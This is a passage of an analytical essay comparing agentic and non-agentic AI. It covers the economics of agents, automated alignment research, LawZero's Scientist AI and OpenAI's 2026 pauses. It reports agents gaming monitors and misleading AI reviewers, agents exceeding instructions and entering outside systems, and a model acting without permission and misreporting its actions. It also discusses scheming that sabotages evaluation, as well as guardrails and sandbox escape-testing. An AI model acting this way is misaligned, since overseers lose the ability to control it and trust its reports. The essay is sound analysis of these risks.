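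Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values, simulating 2025 to 2045 each time. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. Agent World's economy was between 3 and 3.6 times as large by 2045, depending on which of the report's summary figures one uses.

A few extreme runs account for much of this. An economy that grows at 5.8% for 20 years ends up only about 2.1 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%, but the average size ratio is higher because agents multiply explosively in some runs. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points, which would still make Agent World about 1.7 times as large. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

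The model assumes that developers have solved alignment, that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, and that the economy adjusts without friction. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits rather than a forecast. He also calls the direction of the result unsurprising, because in the model the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World.

The two worlds differ in generality as well as agency. Tool World contains narrow systems, while Agent World has AGI. A very capable general model that only answers questions fits neither. Such a model might make a researcher five or ten times as productive, far above the 90% Sytsma allows for tools. So 3.8 points is too high an estimate of what a society would lose by keeping general models non-agentic, although it may be fair for a society that gave up general models altogether.

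The report also estimates that, to justify forgoing agents until 2045, the benefits in safety, stability or fairness would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how averse people are to risk. Someone who thinks agents carry a substantial chance of ending civilisation would think the benefits exceed that. But a company deciding what to sell next year receives the revenue from agents and bears only a small part of the risk.

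### What agents earn

Anthropic announced on 12 February 2026 that Claude Code's run-rate revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year (quoted in Willison 2026). Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that two rivals, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, were at about $2 billion and $1 billion early in 2026. These are large sums for such new products, though adding them up would count some money twice, since Cursor pays other companies for the models it uses.

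Anthropic's total revenue has grown much further since then. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Demand for Anthropic's models was already growing extremely fast before Claude Code existed, so agents may not explain all of this growth. Revenue rose more than ninefold in 2024, before Claude Code, and about twelvefold in 2025. Growth has since slowed. By the figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 47% from the second to the third.

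Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, which gives the company a reason to prefer agents whether or not they work better. If a chatbot uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question and an agent uses 400,000 on the same problem (both figures are invented), the agent brings in 200 times as much revenue at the same price per token. Customers will pay for this only if the agent saves enough time to justify the price, which it often will because programmers are expensive.

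The simplest explanation is that laboratories make AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Laboratories also face pressure from rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which requires agents that do research.

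### Why the benefits may come slowly

Revenue measures how much customers pay for agents, not how much they gain. Some of the gain is lost if agents write code faster than people can review it. Anthropic warns in its own filing, as Franzen notes, that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace. By Gwern's argument, a company whose reviewers can't keep up has more reason to remove them.

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but an agent that negotiates purchases needs information from colleagues who may not want to share it, a legal status that suppliers recognise, and a manager willing to sign the deals it makes. Bryan compares this to farming in 1885. Electric light and a car to drive to market were easy to foresee, but the larger gains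 came from tractors and electric pumps, which needed new implements, larger farms, mechanics and power grids.

This gives non-agentic products an advantage that is missing from Gwern's argument. A product that answers questions fits into existing offices, which probably helped chatbots spread before agents did. Legal uncertainty could prolong the advantage, since according to Anthropic's filing it is also unclear when an agent's actions bind the organisation using it. But neither obstacle has stopped firms from buying agents so far, and which system gets deployed first depends more on what customers buy than on what they gain from it.

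### A task with no ordinary customer

An office buys an agent to save its employees' time on work they do every week. A pivotal task would happen once, and the people responsible for it would have very different reasons to keep humans involved. Suppose the task takes 20,000 actions and a person needs 10 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 3,300 hours, or three weeks for 20 reviewers working eight hours a day, including weekends. A firm that fixes bugs could never afford this, but the expense would be small for a task on which civilisation depends. Three weeks is also a short delay, even if developers have only three months before AGI spreads.

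So the economic argument for agents is much weaker for a pivotal task, as long as people can understand what they are checking. If they can't, as Yudkowsky expects with nanotechnology, the three weeks of review add very little safety. A team in a hurry would then be tempted to remove the reviewers, since doing so would save time and sacrifice almost no safety.

Office demand still affects which systems exist when somebody attempts the task. Companies are spending their money on training models to act, so the most capable model available will probably be one trained to be sold as an agent. A careful team could remove its loop and tools and use it only to answer questions, but the model would keep what it had learned from millions of practice tasks, including a habit of working around obstacles. To get a model without that habit, the team would have to train one itself or find a developer who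 had kept an earlier version and continued improving it.

General models may be good at planning for a period while agents are still poor, and a team could use a non-agentic model during that period. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that non-agentic models also speed up the agents that follow, because an agent can draw on the accumulated planning ability. In software, such a period lasted roughly from ChatGPT in late 2022 to the coding agents of 2025, but the models of those years were far too weak for a pivotal task. A stronger model would have no such period if its developer released it as an agent on the first day, which is now the normal way to sell a model.

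## AI systems that do alignment research

Laboratories use their own agents for alignment research, which Ngo proposed as a pivotal task in 2021. Agents have done this research well where a program can score each attempt, but they have done badly at AI research that only an expert can judge. It is also unclear how much of the successful work needed an agent.

### Whether faster alignment research would be pivotal

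The case for automating alignment research starts from a shortage of researchers, which copies of an AI could make up for. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is building an automated AI researcher partly to help solve alignment, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people expect AIs that build their own successors to make a breakthrough on safety.

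If this work produced a reliable way to align AIs far more capable than people, a developer could build such an AI without losing control of it, but a careless rival could still ignore the method. The method would be pivotal only if it was cheap enough for every developer to adopt, or if the first developer to use it had its aligned AI stop the other developers.

Faster alignment research isn't enough either, because the same agents also speed up capabilities research. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, a solution to alignment is ten years away and an AI that needs it is five years away. If agents make both kinds of research four times as fast, the solution takes two and a half years and the AI arrives in fifteen months. With these invented figures, the solution arrives first only if agents speed up alignment research more than twice as much as capabilities research.

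Some people doubt that developers can safely hand alignment research over to AI. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do it would be too dangerous to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that remains even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise, so AIs could produce a compelling case that the next model is safe, with critical errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. The developers would then go ahead in false confidence, whereas they could stop if they knew the research had failed.

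Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests, as a partial answer, that developers could automate empirical research first and use it to test and improve their methods for evaluating other alignment research. But this gets harder if the AIs doing the research might be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims), because they could sabotage the methods meant to catch them.

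### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's published experiments concern problems on which progress is easy to measure. In the first, Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as people might one day have to supervise AIs smarter than they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of work, for about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The gap is the difference between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would get if trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 (invented numbers), recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4, and recovering 23% would mean 64.6.

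Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public tests can measure. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to train a small open model to behave better.

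Four agents first survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, with access to one another's results and code. Each reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method, and writes a short paper describing it before seeing how it performs. AI monitors check that the code matches the paper and does not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the result.

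The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. The program takes the geometric mean of the scores on the three to five tests for each failure, so a method that closes half the gap on two of three tests and none on the third scores 0 overall. An ordinary average would give it 0.33. The program also rejects any method that makes the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

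The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures in a further test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

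Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, by which time they would have scored about 20 methods at an even pace. Their first attempts were therefore usually worse than the best of about four human ideas. Still, the agents were cheap. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost $128 plus the graphics processors, while one researcher cost $1,200 for a full eight hours.

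Having a person choose the direction did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment shows only that they could choose among directions without help.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight involved misleading the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

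A smaller experiment came closer to aligning a stronger successor, which a pivotal use would require. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result covers only the ten chosen failures, and the agents would have had no way to measure improvement on a failure without a test for it. Anthropic first published the main study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

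### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's index of research automation covers the company's AI research as a whole, most of which is not alignment research. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, but did none of it fully autonomously.

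Anthropic built these figures from internal messages and documents, and its own models made the ratings. If the models overrate AI's contribution, the 26% is too high. A constant bias would affect the trend less, but the trend could also be wrong if people began to document their use of agents more thoroughly.

The company also disclosed that in a sample week in July, about 6% of its research computing went to safety, as did 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so these figures are conservative. Even so, most of the automated effort goes to making AI more capable. Alignment could still gain more from automation if its problems are easier for agents, but Chen and colleagues expect the opposite. They warn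 that the harder failures may appear only when agents work for several days, which would make each attempted fix much slower to test.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for an AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

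The agents still needed a good deal of help from people. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A one-line correction counts the same as a complete change of plan, so this is a poor measure of how much help the agents needed. But OpenAI found that they needed more steering as tasks became more complex, and the definition of an intern includes tasks several times longer than these. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

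### Research that only an expert can judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without that steering. It took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question for up to six days with web access, computing power and $3,000 to spend on its model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who had submitted the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

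The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both groups of human authors clearly rejected the results, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the human authors. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided they had failed, and presented this weak evidence as a real finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

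Two papers make a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias probably doesn't explain scores this low, but we can't infer from them how often agents would fail on other questions or how long the weakness will last.

Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, where it did very well. The tasks differed in many ways, but it likely did better there because Chen and colleagues had already decided what counted as success. Their agents learned within about an hour whether an idea had worked, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to start again. Much of alignment research requires such decisions, including the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

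### Which parts of research need autonomy

Proposing a method does not require autonomy. The 28 human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study wrote down an idea and left others to carry it out, and a model that only answers questions could do the same. It would probably need to see how earlier ideas had scored to improve on them, but a person or a simple program can put those results into its prompt.

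Criticism doesn't require autonomy either, because a critic can read a paper and list its faults. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents were free to redesign the work to fix these problems, but they mostly added caveats and carried on.

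AI systems can also write mathematical proofs without autonomy, as OpenAI showed with an Olympiad model that used no tools. This helps with alignment only where somebody can state the problem formally.

Long experiments are harder to run without an AI that can act on its own. A three-day training run may crash overnight, run out of storage or start producing nonsense, and someone has to notice and fix it. People could do this on a model's advice, but they would need to be available all the time. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write code, and their use of agents to monitor runs and give technical help has grown notably since.

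However, human approval causes proportionally less delay when experiments are longer. If a person takes an hour to review a proposal before a 30-minute training run, each attempt takes three times as long. The same review before a week-long run adds 0.6% to the total time. A team could therefore let an agent keep a long run going while people decide which run to start next, with advice from a non-agentic model. The agent would need permission to restart a crashed job, but not to choose the research.

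### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the same model on the same research task with and without autonomy, so they cannot show whether a non-agentic system would have been enough. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) makes a partial comparison, in which an agent for fixing safety failures did better than "non-adaptive baselines". This suggests that adjusting to results helps, but a non-agentic system could also adjust if a fixed program passed the results back to a model that only answers questions. *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a personal website's summary of Anthropic's April experiment, reports that prescribing the agents' workflow made them do worse. This is some evidence that freedom over the workflow helps, but both versions used agents.

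Chen and colleagues' set-up would make the full comparison fairly easy. Each round already begins in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what the agent has tried. An ordinary program could give the model those notes, the survey and the latest scores, ask it for one training method, and run the code it returned. If the code failed, the program would send back the error message. The model could not browse the web, but Chen and colleagues detected no loss in the single run where they removed their agents' internet access.

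This would still be a loop around a model, which is how Ucar imagined turning an oracle into an agent. But the program would allow only one kind of action, training and testing a small model, so the system would be agentic only in the narrow way that AlphaProof is. It would probably do nearly as well as the agents on these ten failures. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, already improves algorithms in a similar way: a language model proposes programs, and an automatic search tests them and keeps looking for better ones.

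Laboratories already had coding agents built for customers, and using them for alignment research was easier than designing a restricted system. The agents' success is therefore very weak evidence of when a non-agentic system could first have done this work.

If undetected errors are the main danger, a critic that can find subtle mistakes in safety arguments may be more useful to alignment research than more agents running more experiments. The critic would not need to act on what it found. Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system, is partly meant as a research aid of this kind.

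## Scientist AI: a non-agentic system built on purpose

Scientist AI is the main attempt to build a highly capable general system that stays non-agentic. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, proposed it with 12 co-authors in February 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. By late November 2026 LawZero had published a detailed theory of the system but had not released a model.

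In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs three properties of agents to be dangerous: intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world. They conclude that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology-only AI would know less than an ordinary AGI, whereas Scientist AI would know as much as possible but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

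They define a goal as a preference among outcomes. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs has no goal if its training only rewards fitting the data. If its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs, it has a very slight goal.

### How Scientist AI would work

The first of the design's two parts is a world model, which generates theories to explain a body of data. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what. The model weights every theory by how well it predicts the data and how short it is, rather than selecting a single one. Every extra bit of length halves the weight, so a theory ten bits longer than an equally accurate rival gets 1/1,024 of the rival's weight.

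An inference machine, which is a neural network, then takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories by weight. Suppose two theories about a new drug have equal weight. One gives it a 1% chance of damaging the liver and the other a 60% chance. The inference machine should report 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.305, or 30.5%. A network trained in the usual way might rely only on the first theory and report 1%.

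No computer could average over every possible theory, so the network has to learn an approximation, partly from imaginary examples generated by the world model. Bengio and his colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network and a huge number of practice games to play well. They expect the system to need much less real data than a language model does.

Most of the available data is text by people who have goals and sometimes lie, and a language model learns to write as they do. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would assess separately whether the sentence is true. It could then explain a lie by the liar's motives without learning to lie.

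The system also keeps no memory between questions and always gives the same answer to the same question, so it has nowhere to store a plan. A forecast can still make itself true. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction that the bank will survive might also have come true, so the AI would have a choice between two correct answers. Users can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

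Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only on small theories in particular fields, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up. It is therefore uncertain when Scientist AI could be built, because of this technical problem as well as a lack of money.

### What it is for

The first intended use is scientific research, where the system would suggest hypotheses and experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of the rule, and block the action if the probability is too high. Finally, the system could help people work out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrusted agent would be a poor adviser on this because it might hide a flaw in the design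 for its own purposes.

The guardrail could be ready well before the other two. For the short term, Bengio and his co-authors propose adapting an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. This would be fairly cheap, but the guardrail would inherit whatever the model had learned from imitating people. They want to train the full system from scratch to avoid that.

### The safety case of 2026

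*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published by LawZero in July 2026, argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The argument depends on a rule called consequence invariance, under which training may never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers can't choose between two saved versions by how well they forecast after release, because that would favour a version that influenced events to match its own forecasts. They can, however, add what happened after release to the data for a later system.

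The main result is a simple inequality:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

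Bengio and Richardson's team expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all support the same plan. If the guardrail had to miss 40 separate dangers for a plan to go ahead, and had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, its chance of missing all 40 would be 10^−40. But errors in a neural network often share a cause, which could make the chance far higher. The team acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that the argument weakens if harmful errors happen to lie in directions in which training leaves a network free to vary.

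Nobody has measured C or R. The inequality takes only a few lines to prove if C is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. The team suggests testing part of that reasoning by checking whether the signals that steer training can be used to tell which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous. If they can, training might select the dangerous ones by accident.

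Checking answers one at a time can also miss risk that builds up across many answers. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that adds 1% or more to the chance of a disaster. A hundred answers that each add an independent 0.5% would all get through, and together they would make a disaster about 39% likely. The safety case therefore needs a separate assumption that the whole series of answers is safe. The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor.

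One practical gap is in the first stage of the system, which has to sort its data into facts and claims. The safety case specifies what this stage must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

### The loop

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that a simple loop could turn Scientist AI into an agent, just as Ucar suggested for an oracle. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers, supported by security measures and laws. The screening should work on customers, because they have to use the developer's copy. But someone who stole the model could leave out the screening and use the model to build a highly capable agent.

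By 2026 the loop had become part of the plan. Ordinary, readable code would decide when to search a database or run a program, and the guardrail would check the code's actions. Any goals would be written in the code, where an auditor could find them. This is an advantage because a commercial model's trained habits are much harder to inspect.

It is a much weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who thinks a sufficiently effective plan is dangerous wherever it comes from. The 2025 paper concedes that asking the system for plans could bring back the risk of harmful sub-goals such as seeking power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction, so even the organisation founded to build a non-agentic system expects to need some agency around it.

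### Experiments and practice

Another objection is that good science requires choosing actions. Yudkowsky told Ngo that designing an experiment is a form of planning. In the 2025 design, a separate network proposes experiments, favouring those expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and people decide whether to run them. For example, if two theories are equally likely, an experiment settles the question if they predict opposite results but is useless if they predict the same one.

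This is planning only one step ahead, and the system gains nothing by planning further. The main danger is that interfering with the source of the data might look like an easy way to get informative results. Bengio and his co-authors would rule out such interference by having the system reason about a world in which its own computations have no effect.

Competition is a harder problem, since agents might beat any non-agentic system. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and Richardson's team reply that the code around the predictor can search, run programs and gather information. But the predictor itself must not train on the results of its own actions, because that would again select its outputs for their consequences. Companies made their agents useful largely by training them this way.

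LawZero claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be true of predictions. But a system that has never practised long programming jobs will probably do them worse than one that has practised thousands, so Scientist AI could lose most of the market to agents even if it were the best forecaster in the world.

### If others build agents anyway

Bengio and his co-authors designed the guardrail partly because they expected other people to build agents despite the risks. They also hope that safer ways to get the benefits of AI would make it easier for governments to agree on rules. The guardrail helps careful developers, but reckless ones can decline to use it. The researchers accept that treaties would reduce this danger without removing it.

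For that reason, they write, humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one. Such a defence would be a pivotal task if it lasted. Under this plan, a non-agentic system would do the research, and an agentic system built with its help would then carry out the task.

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio is increasingly confident of succeeding within a reasonable time. He also recognises that most leading laboratories, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs, still prefer agents.

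### What LawZero has to work with

LawZero started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the initial funding at $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. LawZero (2025) then announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. By February 2026 it had about 30 employees and planned to grow to more than 100. The Globe and Mail reported that month that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to give LawZero more money, and that over $100 million was under discussion.

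Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it took in as much as LawZero's first $30 million about every eight hours, and would take in $100 million in just over a day. Revenue is not the same as research spending, but the gap is too large for any plausible adjustment to close. The leading developers also employ thousands of people. In October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging employees who prioritise safety to leave those companies. A few dozen experienced researchers would transform LawZero if they joined.

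The difference in computing power is harder to measure. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and test core components of Scientist AI. The experiments LawZero has published are modest. Of the three papers on its research page, one is the 2025 proposal, another is a non-technical overview, and the third tests existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In that study, the researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often identified the sentence perfectly. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such disturbances might also be able to detect when it is being trained. But the study used other developers' language models, so it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work.

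Thirty people may be enough, since the AlphaFold 2 paper had only slightly more authors. But that team had much more money and a single, well-defined problem.

Bengio doesn't expect LawZero to pay for a full-scale system. According to TRT World, he told The Guardian that the aim is to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to fund training at the scale of the leading models. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Delay therefore makes a guardrail more expensive to build. To use invented figures, if matching the best agents cost $1 billion today and the cost tripled each year, a guardrail built after a two-year demonstration would cost $9 billion.

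When the full system is deployed therefore depends mostly on people outside LawZero. A guardrail adapted from an existing model could be deployed much sooner, and a laboratory that already sells agents would have a commercial reason to want one. Capable agents are already on the market, so Scientist AI can't be the first powerful general system. It could still be the first used for a pivotal task, but only if somebody pays for it before agents become good enough to do the task.

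### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft, which has far more money than LawZero, has also announced limits on AI autonomy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence". He described AI that works on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, within limits, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

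Microsoft's products were becoming more agentic at the time. Its subsidiary GitHub already offered a coding agent that could work on a programming task in the background and submit the result for review. Later that month, Microsoft announced Agent 365, a service for companies that need to keep track of many agents. Neither product contradicts Suleyman outright, since he was describing future systems and an agent can have limits. But they show that one team's stated aims do little to constrain what a large company sells.

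Suleyman's limits would also be easier to remove than Scientist AI's. Scientist AI would be non-agentic because of how LawZero trained it, so making it agentic would take some work. Suleyman's limits are a policy that Microsoft could relax whenever a rival's more autonomous product started to win customers.

### Whether money could change the order

Investment might still change which kind of AI comes first. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the order in which AI transforms different parts of life isn't fixed. Funders could speed up some technologies and slow the adoption of others.

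The essay compares kinds of change rather than agentic and non-agentic systems. It describes one path as unusually dangerous: AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligent agents, while the world's institutions are still much as they are now. The essay favors a path on which AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and cooperate, so that people are better prepared for powerful agents. A trustworthy source of probabilities would fit well into the second path.

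Forethought expects early changes to be easier to influence than later ones because people can predict them better and few are working on them yet. AI may do most of the work on later problems. But Forethought warns that the order may already be settled in some cases, and it doesn't estimate how much money would be needed to change the order.

How much Scientist AI would benefit from extra money depends on why it doesn't exist yet. Money would help a great deal if the method works and LawZero lacks only staff and chips, but much less if the inference methods don't scale or nobody can write the missing algorithm that separates facts from claims. Funders could learn which is true by paying for a mid-sized version and comparing its forecasts with those of an ordinary language model trained at the same cost. This would take a small fraction of what laboratories spend on agents. If a well-funded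 team tried and failed, that would be some of the first good evidence that technical obstacles, and not just neglect, are holding back general non-agentic systems.

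## Whether developers hold back: the pauses and limited releases of 2026

Scientist AI is more likely to be ready in time if the companies that build agents slow down. They slowed down several times in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their instructions and got into other organisations' computer systems. These pauses meant giving something up, unlike the limits Microsoft announced for future systems.

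A developer can limit what a system does by itself, limit who may use it, delay its release, or never release it. Only the first makes the system less agentic. The others restrict customers' access, but the developer can still use the system in-house, which is probably where anyone attempting a pivotal task would run it.

### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended its own staff's access to a model for long-running tasks. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

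OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI meanwhile did smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment, and that the extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

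General models become good agents in large part through reinforcement learning on long tasks, so pausing that training delays agents in particular. Non-agentic systems might catch up if every developer paused it for two years and kept training models on text, but a two-week pause at one company is far too short for that.

OpenAI came closest to limiting agency itself in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models after a further incident on the 20th. A model without tools can only answer, so a permanent rule would have made OpenAI's best models non-agentic, but this one lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October.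 The resumed work was internal, so customers probably kept their agents throughout.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has resumed training but now bars internet access during it. During the pause, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

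OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much its research slowed while its best models had no tools. That figure would be one of the few direct measurements of how much a laboratory benefits from its models' agency.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1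 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Earlier models had tended to give up on difficult tasks, and this one did so less. Customers want an agent that keeps going, but such an agent is also more likely to continue when it should have stopped to ask. OpenAI chose limits on autonomy over a better product, and developers would commonly have to make that kind of choice for non-agentic systems to become more widely used.

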